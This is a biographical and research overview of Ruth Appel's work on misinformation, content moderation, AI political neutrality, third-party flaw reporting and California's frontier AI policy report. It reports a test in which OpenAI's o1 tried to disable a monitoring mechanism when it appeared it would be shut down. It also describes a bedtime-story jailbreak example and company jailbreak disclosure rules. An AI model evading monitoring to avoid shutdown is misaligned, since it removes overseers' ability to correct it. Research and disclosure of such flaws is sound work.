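# Ruth Appel: research on online platforms, frontier AI policy and the economics of AI use

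## Training and research on online platforms at Stanford

Ruth E. Appel is a social scientist who studies how social media and artificial intelligence (AI) affect society, and how companies and governments might govern them. Her doctoral research at Stanford University dealt with misinformation (false or misleading content, whatever the poster's intent) and content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, label or demote users' posts). She turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, in three conference papers in 2025, one of which she wrote alone. She also contributed to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, and later joined the team behind Anthropic's *Economic Research*, which tracks how people use AI across the economy.

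Appel earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the University of Mannheim and a master's in public policy at Sciences Po in Paris, followed by a master's in computer science and a PhD in political communication at Stanford. According to Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS), she also worked as a research associate at Duke University's Center for Advanced Hindsight and interned at Google and the EU Delegation to the United Nations. She was a PhD fellow at PACS in 2022–23. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science aimed at public problems, made her a PhD fellow in 2022 and a postdoctoral fellow for 2024–25.

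The oldest papers on Appel's "Academic Writing" list are about psychological targeting, which means building psychological profiles of people from data such as their Facebook Likes and using those profiles to influence them at scale. In 2020, she, Sandra Matz and Michal Kosinski argued that privacy rules should consider how companies use data as well as who collects it. In a 2022 chapter, she, Matz and Brian Croll added that users cannot protect their privacy on their own.

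### Why partisans disagree about removing false posts

Appel's project as a PhD fellow at Stanford Impact Labs was about censorship and partisanship. Appel opened an article for The Conversation with the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in April 2022 and halted three weeks later amid Republican objections. Appel then asked why Democrats and Republicans see content moderation so differently.

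The usual explanation for why Democrats and Republicans disagree about content moderation is that they disagree about what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) call this the fact gap in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. People tend to believe claims that suit their side, so a Democrat and a Republican who both want false posts taken down will still pick different posts. The researchers add two other explanations. The first is strategic party promotion, in which someone may know that a headline is false and still want it left up because it hurts the other party. The second is a preference gap, a difference in how much false content people want removed, whichever party the content helps and even when they agree that it is false.

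These explanations imply different reactions to a headline that everyone accepts as false. If the fact gap were the only explanation, Democrats and Republicans would want the headline removed equally often. If party promotion played a role, people would be more eager to remove it when it hurt their own party. If there were a preference gap, one party would want more removal than the other, regardless of which party the headline hurt.

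The researchers tried to create that situation in a survey that Ipsos, a market research company, ran for the Knight Foundation in the summer of 2021. Ipsos used a panel of US adults that it describes as a representative random sample. The analysis covers 1,120 English-speaking respondents who identified as Democrats or Republicans. It excluded independents because no headline could count as being on their side. Each respondent saw two headlines in random order, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. The headlines came from a bank of 18 that the fact-checking site Snopes had labelled false. In one that suited Republicans, Joe Biden broke his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Each headline appeared beside a notice that third-party fact-checkers had established it as false.

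Respondents then answered three questions: whether the social media company should remove the headline, whether removal would be censorship, and whether they would report the headline as harmful. They also rated its accuracy on a four-point scale. The main analysis is a linear regression:

$$Y_{ia} = \gamma_D D_i + \gamma_R R_i + \beta_D (D_i \cdot Hd_a) + \beta_R (R_i \cdot Hr_a) + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

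Here $Y_{ia}$ is 1 if respondent $i$ answers yes about headline $a$, and 0 otherwise. $D_i$ and $R_i$ indicate the respondent's party, and $Hd_a$ and $Hr_a$ indicate whether the headline suits Democrats or Republicans. When the headline suits the other party, the $\beta$ terms drop out, so $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_R$ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answer yes. The difference between these shares is the preference gap. Each $\beta$ is the change in a party's share when the headline suits that party instead, which is party promotion.

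For removal, $\gamma_D$ was 0.75 and $\gamma_R$ was 0.34, a gap of 41 percentage points. Democrats were 11 points less likely to support removing headlines that suited their party. Republicans supported removal about a third of the time, regardless of which party the headline hurt.

| Answer about a false headline | Democrats, all headlines | Republicans, all headlines | Democrats minus Republicans, headlines that suit the other party | Change among Democrats when the headline suits them |
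|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% | +41 points | −11 points |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% | +30 points | −13 points |
| Removing it is censorship | 29% | 65% | −37 points | no clear change |

Despite the notice, respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate, and they were more likely to believe headlines that suited their own side. Democrats believed 25% of those headlines and 11% of the others, while Republicans believed 32% and 21%. A fact gap therefore remained in the experiment, and it might explain some of the difference over removal.

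Appel and colleagues first checked this by looking only at respondents who had rated the headline inaccurate. The preference gap stayed the same, with Republicans half as likely as Democrats to want the headline removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. The gap also remained when they looked only at the eight headlines that both parties on average judged inaccurate by similar margins. Finally, they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through an intermediate step, here belief in the headline. Belief explained very little of the preference gap. The evidence for party promotion was weaker, because belief explained about 62% of Democrats' leniency over removing their own side's headlines, leaving around four percentage points that could be strategic.

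None of these checks is conclusive. People who accept a fact-checker's verdict are not a random sample of their party, and although they resembled the full sample in age, gender, income and education, they may differ in ways nobody measured. Eight headlines is also a small number. But a rough calculation from the belief figures supports the same conclusion. Republicans were ten percentage points more likely than Democrats to believe headlines that suited the other party. Even if no one who believed a headline wanted it removed, and everyone else was equally likely to want it removed regardless of party, the gap in support for removal would be at most ten points, compared with the actual gap of 41.

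Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, that partisan differences persisted among respondents whose beliefs about the topic were accurate. On Holocaust denial, one of their scenarios, beliefs converged across the parties, but views on removal still differed by about 30%.

It is less clear what the preference gap consists of. In the regression, it is whatever difference between the parties remains after accounting for the headline's slant. Appel and colleagues had called it a "value gap" in a January 2023 preprint. The later name is more careful, because the gap could come from moral values or identity, which rarely change, or from people adopting their party leaders' positions, in which case it might shift when the leaders do. Appel and colleagues point out that Lindner and Nosek, in work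 from 2009, found Democrats keener than Republicans to protect free speech, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trait. On her website, Appel describes the preference gap as "deeply rooted", but the experiment gives no grounds for choosing that explanation over the influence of party leaders.

The authors also raise the possibility that Republicans want less moderation because they think the system singles them out. Part of the gap would then be a disagreement about facts after all, but about how platforms behave rather than whether a headline is true.

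The gap may not extend to every kind of content. The headlines were all political and disparaged politicians of the opposing party. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that partisans agree on what hate speech to censor but do not know that they agree.

The survey also differed from a real platform. Clicking "remove" in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent or anyone else, unlike flagging a real post, and respondents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment was part of a larger survey, so the team could not pay people for answers that reflected what they would really do. The headlines were balanced between the parties, while on actual platforms misinformation that suits Republicans is more common. Platforms also moderate through rules and large, often professional, workforces, so individual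 users' preferences about particular headlines may matter less than the survey suggests.

The respondents could also choose only between removing a post and doing nothing. Appel and colleagues suggest testing whether the parties could agree on milder steps, such as flagging false posts or showing them to fewer people. They also suggest debating the general procedures of moderation instead of single posts, because the parties might disagree less about procedures. In 2023 there was no evidence for either idea. Appel, Pan and Roberts have since begun a follow-up on how partisanship shapes preferences for moderation in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

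### A vaccine game and a study of fake accounts

If half the country regards removing posts as censorship, it makes sense to look for measures that leave posts up, such as helping readers resist misleading arguments. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested Bad Vaxx, an online game that takes about 15 minutes. The game is based on inoculation theory, the idea that warning people and showing them a weakened version of a misleading argument should help them resist the full version later.

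Players meet four characters, each of whom uses a trick common in vaccine misinformation. Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge fakes expertise, Ali Natural claims that natural things are better, and Mystic Mac promotes conspiracy theories. The player tries to defeat them in the "good" version of the game, and becomes their apprentice and helps spread the misinformation in the "evil" version. Either version could plausibly have worked better, since playing the villain might make people uneasy enough to put up defences, while playing the hero is closer to what a social media user would do.

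The team ran three trials and registered its hypotheses in advance. It recruited 690 Americans in November 2020, 557 in January 2021 and a representative sample of 1,079 in October 2021, for a total of 2,326. The team randomly assigned participants to play the good version, the evil version or, as a control, at least seven minutes of Tetris. Everyone then rated 12 social media posts about vaccines. On average, half the posts used one of the tricks, and the rest were neutral counterparts. For example, one manipulative post claimed that the government was wiping a vaccine database to hide injuries, while its counterpart announced the launch of a database on vaccine injuries.

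Players did modestly better than the Tetris group. In the largest trial, the Tetris group rated the manipulative posts 5.35 out of 7 for manipulativeness on average, compared with 5.71 among people who played the good version and 5.78 among those who played the evil one. Across all three trials, the good version improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.31 standard deviations, and the evil version by 0.16. In a separate task in the third trial, participants had to identify which trick, if any, a headline used. Players got 53% right and the Tetris group 47%. Players did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, which is to be expected because the game teaches tricks, not facts about vaccines.

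The pooled results show no sign that the game made players suspicious of everything, which is a concern with such training. Players rated the neutral posts about the same as the Tetris group did, and those who had played the good version were more willing to share them.

The second claim in the title, that the game reduces willingness to share misinformation, has weaker support. Willingness to share the manipulative posts did not fall significantly in any of the three trials alone. Pooling the trials gives a drop of 0.13 standard deviations for the good version and no significant drop for the evil one. Appel and colleagues note that few participants wanted to share such posts to begin with, so willingness had little room to fall. Participants also gave their ratings right after the game and reported only intentions, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether anyone later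 posted differently.

*Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* compared an Arabic version of a related game, Cranky Uncle – Vaccine, with a video about climate change and found no clinically significant difference. Because the game and audience were different, this does not overturn the result for Bad Vaxx, but it is a reason not to expect the same effect from every such game.

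Platforms can also act against accounts without deciding whether their posts are true. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes networks of accounts that deceive people about who is behind them. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 49 such networks that targeted Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta had classed 13 as efforts to manipulate public debate and the other 36 as money-making operations that used political content to attract people, usually to send them to outside websites and profit from their clicks.

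Earlier researchers mostly had to estimate exposure indirectly, for instance from who followed an account, but this team had Meta's records of what appeared on users' screens. The networks reached at least 37 million US adults on Facebook (15% of those active there) and 3 million on Instagram (2%). On Facebook, the money-making networks reached more people than the political ones (27.7 million compared with 15.3 million), and some people saw both.

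Three networks accounted for over 70% of everyone reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm that ran fake profiles on behalf of the nonprofit Turning Point USA. Only 1.3 million Facebook users saw its posts directly from its accounts, while some 13 million saw them because somebody outside the network had reshared them. Under 6% of the Facebook users who saw any network's content reshared it, but resharing accounted for most of the reach of the most widely seen networks. Taking down fake accounts doesn't change the habits of the real people who pass their posts on. Jennifer Pan, the senior author, wondered in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* whether those people would act differently if they knew that a post was clickbait.

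Among study participants who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues also compared survey answers and news clicks between people who had and had not seen posts from two of the money-making networks, the only ones with enough exposed participants. Those who had seen the posts were worse at telling true information from false and clicked on more partisan news. Most of these differences disappeared once the team adjusted for how the groups had differed beforehand. However, sensitivity tests showed that unmeasured differences between people could easily have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one, so the study leaves open whether the networks did harm.

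The project had 32 authors, 13 of them at Meta. Appel was one of four academic lead authors and contributed to the design, analysis and writing, while Young Mie Kim, Pan and Yiqing Xu had final control over the text. Meta paid for the data collection and agreed not to make publication depend on the findings. The academics took no payment from Meta for the work, but many declared other ties to the company. Appel declared that she had attended a Meta event where the company covered food, travel or lodging.

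The harder problem is that everything known about the networks came from Meta. The company decided which accounts belonged to a network and, despite repeated requests, gave only a limited explanation of how. It had not kept all the data. The data also leave out networks that Meta never caught, as well as comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. The 37 million figure is therefore probably too low, and nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

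## Applying lessons from social media to AI: three papers of 2025

Appel had three papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference, in July 2025. All three are position papers, which argue for a view rather than mainly report new results. She was the sole author of the paper on regulation, second of 12 authors on the paper about political neutrality, and third of 34 on the paper about reporting flaws in AI systems. According to Appel's publication list, ICML selected the papers on regulation and neutrality for oral presentations and the paper on flaws for a spotlight.

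### What AI regulation could take from social media

There is wide agreement that governments should regulate generative AI, but not on whether to extend existing laws or write entirely new ones. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) argues that this debate can draw on the debates and evidence about regulating social media, which she expects would save time and prevent mistakes. She compares the "affordances" of the two technologies, meaning what each allows people to do, and then discusses policies that might carry over.

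The argument requires only that AI share the feature of social media that caused a particular problem, so the two have to be compared one problem at a time.

Generative AI resembles search engines and social media in some obvious ways. Abiri (2025) points out in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that all three centralize control over information, shape content through complex algorithms and rely heavily on user data. Abiri expects familiar problems to follow, including unchecked corporate power and echo chambers. Abiri also rejects calls for novel regulation and the idea that generative AI is revolutionary, which goes further than Appel's argument requires.

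AI also differs from social media in ways that matter for regulators. Social media companies mostly rank, label and remove what other people have written. An AI company's model writes the answer itself, usually in a conversation that nobody else sees. A harmful answer may therefore go unreported if its only reader doesn't realise that anything is wrong, whereas a harmful post may draw complaints from many of the people who see it.

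*Position* (2025), the version that Appel published at ICML, makes four recommendations. The first is to counter both bias and perceptions of bias, since people may distrust even a system that treats them fairly. Appel suggests transparency and access for researchers, which let outsiders check what a company is doing; oversight boards, which take some contested decisions away from the company; and democratic input, which gives the public a say in the rules. Carozza and Nossel, two members of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, also draw lessons from social media in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025).

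Appel next recommends addressing specific concerns, such as young people's wellbeing and the integrity of elections, and investing in trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse and harm on a service. This is practical because a government can act on a known harm without first deciding how to govern AI as a whole. The concerns also carry over fairly directly from social media to AI. Carozza and Nossel mention allegations that AI can push troubled teenagers toward suicide, and a chatbot that gives the wrong polling place harms voters of any party.

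She also wants more support for computational social science, which uses large datasets and computational methods to study society. This is her own field, so she has a stake in the recommendation, but her study of fake accounts is decent evidence for it. The team could measure how many people the networks reached only because Meta shared its records. Similarly, outsiders can test how a chatbot answers, but only the company can see what millions of people ask it.

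The last recommendation is to take a more global perspective. Appel's own collaborations show that this is hard. The neutrality paper tested language models with questions centred on the United States, and a later project on reporting flaws consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

Appel's leading example is accusations of political bias, which are a good test of the analogy between social media and AI. Critics accuse social media companies of ranking posts unfairly and AI companies of building models that produce slanted text and images. In both cases, a private company's choices affect what people see, and outsiders suspect its motives. Opening the system to researchers makes sense for both. It may work even better for AI, because a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times and compare the answers, whereas every social media user's feed is different.

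The analogy with social media is more useful for checking a chatbot for bias than for defining what an unbiased answer would look like. A platform can defend itself by showing that it applied the same rule to posts from both sides. But a chatbot has to write its own answer when a user asks about abortion or taxes, and a rule for treating other people's posts evenly doesn't determine what that answer should be.

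Transparency might not end the dispute either. If the preference gap Appel found over false headlines also exists for chatbots, publishing the rules could just show each side what it objects to. Policies that social media companies have tried offer useful lessons only if someone knows whether they worked.

### How close a chatbot can get to political neutrality

The second ICML paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), is about how a chatbot should answer political questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no system can fully achieve it.

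Neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are a political position too, so moving to the middle doesn't make a system neutral, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult. Human biases enter models through training data and through the human ratings that companies use to teach them which answers to prefer. A model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer, because its answers vary by chance.

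The argument about values is the strongest of these reasons. The others are weaker because a system could be neutral even if nobody could prove it, and better methods might reduce the technical obstacles. Even on values, Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. It would mean justifying political principles without claiming that one idea of the good life is superior.

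They also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. Many people prefer models that reinforce their own views, and a model that gave every side equal space might have to include misinformation. But the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so the researchers look for approximations. They describe eight, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or all the AI systems people use. They rate each on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over what information they get).

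| Level | Technique | What it involves | Where the researchers rate it as weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Utility, user agency |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model says something related without answering | Clarity, user agency |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Single answer | Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
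| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | User agency |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases and their sources | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

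Every technique has drawbacks. Refusal could prevent members of a minority group from learning their rights. A model practising avoidance might respond to a question about how much of the budget should go to schools by stating the pupils' ages, which is safe but unhelpful. Even a relevant fact, such as schools' current share of the budget, could look like an endorsement. Reasonable pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and it can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. Labels are of limited use because biased models can influence even people who know about the bias.

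Uniform neutrality has only one weak rating, but it guarantees consistency, not balance. Fisher and colleagues write it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the question, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of information about the user, such as different locations. A model that gave everyone the same one-sided answer would satisfy this condition, and the researchers acknowledge that individual answers may still be biased.

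The definition of neutrality through diversity has a similar gap. It requires the answers of $n$ systems to vary by more than some threshold $k$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}) > k$$

Variance measures how spread out the answers are, not where they are centred. A market could therefore pass even if every model leaned left, some slightly and others strongly. This matters because most models at the time had a liberal bias, according to research that Fisher and colleagues cite.

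They suggest that developers choose a technique to suit the question, for instance with a decision tree. "Where can I vote?" needs a direct answer, but a question about whether humans cause climate change is harder to classify because people may interpret the tree's questions differently. For whole systems, they propose a "Political Nutrition Label" listing a model's leanings on economic and social issues and possible sources of bias. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

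Governments could also encourage a wider range of political viewpoints in AI, but in the United States the First Amendment limits what they can require. Fisher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. Companies may therefore have to adopt some of Appel's advice about bias voluntarily.

The researchers then tested which techniques models were already using. Their main results cover OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The questions included 44 about voting, 48 about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and 30 harmful ones. The researchers also asked 150 political opinion questions in 20 wordings each, or 3,000 prompts in total. They judged that models should answer questions about voting and rights directly, refuse harmful ones, and give several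 viewpoints or label their bias on matters of opinion.

GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted. It directly answered 89% of the voting questions and 65% of those about rights, refused every harmful question and gave several viewpoints on 99% of the opinion questions. Claude was more cautious than the researchers wanted. It gave several viewpoints on 69% of the questions about rights and avoided another 17%. R1 failed to refuse 83% of the harmful questions, compared with 30% for Llama. R1 also took a side without labelling its bias on 21% of the opinion questions, compared with 8% for Llama.

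These results are for models from early 2025, which newer ones have replaced. One weakness of the method is that GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each dataset, with 75% agreement. That is enough to trust the large difference on harmful questions, but not small differences on sets of a few dozen questions. The ranking also reflects the researchers' view of the right response. Someone who thinks human rights are open to debate might prefer Claude's answers.

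### Reporting flaws from outside the company

Researchers can run tests like this only if companies let them, and companies' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the third ICML paper, addresses this problem. Appel and her co-authors take their model from software security instead of social media, because software companies have long dealt with outsiders finding faults in their products. Appel is listed third, but Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes her and Shayne Longpre of MIT as co-first authors.

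In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a post about the paper, Longpre and Appel (2025) distinguish first-party evaluation by a company's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no contract with the company. Outsiders bring independence and knowledge that a company may lack. They may also find flaws that appear only after release, from false statements to racial bias in medical imaging.

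Software security has well-established ways to handle faults that outsiders find. Companies pay "bug bounties" for them, and researchers follow accepted rules about when to publish. Longpre and Appel describe how little of this existed for AI in 2025. Researchers had no clear legal protection, many companies offered only an email address for reporting faults, and bounties for AI often covered only security faults. An earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven leading developers. Stanford HAI reports that the paper found none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

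The coalition made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow rules of engagement, such as protecting users' privacy.
- Companies should run disclosure programs that cover safety as well as security, with a safe harbor. This is a commitment not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center should pass reports to everyone affected.

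Suppose a researcher discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about stopping a medicine when the question is phrased as a bedtime story. Without a reporting system, she might email the company and hear nothing, post the trick on social media, or keep quiet for fear of losing her account. Under the proposals, she would file a report with the chatbot's name, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the company policy it violates. She would also include how often the flaw occurs, say in 40 of 100 attempts, so the company could tell whether it is common or rare. She could submit the report anonymously, and the safe harbor would protect her if the company identified her.

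The same trick may well work on other companies' chatbots. Appel calls such flaws "transferable", because systems with similar training data or designs often share them. The center would therefore send the report to rival developers and to firms that had built the chatbot into their own apps. It would also set a period for repairs before the public learned the details, because people could use them to exploit any system that had not yet been fixed.

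*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source reporting tool that partly implements this system. Appel is listed among the paper's "top contributors" rather than its lead authors. The paper surveys 12 existing reporting systems and finds that only three allowed anonymous reports. One system asked for as many as 53 pieces of information and another for seven. The paper also finds little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

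With FLARE-AI, the researcher in the example would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw had already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. If it involved such material, the tool would direct her to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, she would complete at least six fields, and the tool would suggest which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report.

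The designers of FLARE-AI consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, when it launched in July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also doesn't store reports centrally, so someone else still has to negotiate when to publish.

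### What companies have adopted and declined

The safe harbor proposal has made some progress. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs and some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, launched a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else sues them. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who finds a flaw shared by several companies' systems would need every affected company to join. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research.

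*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the most detailed account of company policies on reporting jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who look for jailbreaks themselves, reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bounty program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements didn't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about the same flaw, which is the main thing Appel and her co-authors wanted to make possible.

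Anthropic's separate program for cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is much closer to their proposal. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and covers a narrow set of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of its cyber abilities.

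Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programs, where they had such programs. Google said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directed people to reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also say that one of them emailed SpaceXAI about a severe jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both writers want companies to be more open to work like theirs, but anyone can check most of their claims about the companies' published rules.

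Companies have been more willing to admit evaluators they choose themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the program and its choice of partners but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise. Even full access would not solve the problem raised in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Evaluators under an agreement with the company are closer to Longpre and Appel's second-party category, and an outsider who finds a flaw by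 chance would still need a safe place to report it.

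## The California frontier AI report: Appel's part and the report's advice

In 2025 Appel contributed to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised the state on how to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The report's examples include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

### From a vetoed bill to a report

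In 2024 the California legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which used a training cost of $100 million as the threshold for covering a model. As Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual third-party audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly.

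Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office also named three experts to help the state find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley.

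The three became co-leads of a working group. In December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft, invite comments and finish by summer 2025. It released the draft on 18 March 2025, took comments until 8 April and released the final report on 17 June.

### Who wrote it

The final report lists Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers and Appel as a member of a separate, thirteen-person Writing and Editing Group. The group is listed alphabetically, so her place as first in the group and third in the citation doesn't indicate how much she contributed. According to the report, the group's contributions "varied and included initial drafting, editorial review, and feedback analysis". It attributes no section to any one person. Appel says on her website that she "co-authored" the report, which is fair because she is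 in the byline, but this doesn't establish that any particular recommendation was hers.

In *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the California Governor's Office named only Li, Cuéllar and Chayes as the March draft's authors, and the digital rights group CDT (2025) cited the draft under the same three names. On its feedback form, the working group described the draft as scholarly work from the co-leads. It is therefore unclear whether Appel helped write the draft or only helped revise it.

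Appel's influence is most likely to be found in the section on third-party risk assessment, which overlaps heavily with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Both distinguish first-, second- and third-party evaluation, and both recommend that reports of "transferable" flaws reach every company affected. But the section doesn't cite that paper, and the report's reference list includes nothing by Appel. The section relies instead on earlier work about safe harbors, including a paper that Bommasani co-wrote. The shared ideas could have reached the report through either Appel or Bommasani.

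### Acting before all the evidence is in

The report starts from a dilemma described in an international review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) respond by widening what counts as evidence and recommending rules that would produce more of it.

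The report recommends that policymakers use modeling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The equivalent for AI is testing a model under artificial conditions. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when the test made it appear that the model would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

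Most of the report's historical argument concerns three cases. The early internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its security weaknesses proved hard to remove later. In 1988, a student's program meant to count connected machines compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such predictions were.

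The report bases its motto, "trust but verify", on the last two cases. Developers know their models best, so the state should use their expertise, but someone independent should check what they say.

The cases are better evidence for this principle than for any estimate of how dangerous AI is. By 1954 researchers had already measured a 52% higher death rate among smokers, but the report described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. The report also chose cases where the early warnings were right, so they don't show how often such warnings are wrong.

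### What companies should disclose, and who should check

The report's first practical recommendation is that developers be more open about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards. The report relies on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani also led. The index scored 14 developers on how much they told the public. They averaged 32% for disclosing where their data came from, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce risks, and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

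Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. They make exceptions for sensitive commercial information, which companies could give to the government alone, and for specific vulnerabilities, which developers should have time to fix first. They also argue that many disclosures would take little extra work because companies already produce the information for internal use.

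Some information will come out only if an employee reveals it. Existing whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law. The report therefore suggests that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. It leaves open whether to protect contractors too, which would improve accountability but require more reporting channels. It deliberately doesn't address enforcement or non-disclosure agreements, although legal protections do little to help employees who can't enforce them.

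The report's main argument for third-party evaluation is that even an honest company can disclose only what it knows. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, and the report supports a safe harbor to protect them. More than 350 researchers and advocates had endorsed that idea in an open letter in March 2024.

The report also predicts that published, independently checked results would start a "race to the top" in safety. That is plausible if customers, insurers or courts punish companies with poor results, but the report offers no evidence that they would.

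### Learning from accidents and deciding whom to regulate

Testing before release will miss some problems, so the report recommends a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms or other unwanted incidents that occur once a model is in use. Aviation and medicine already have such systems. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The government would pass the reports to agencies with relevant expertise, which might be able to act under existing law.

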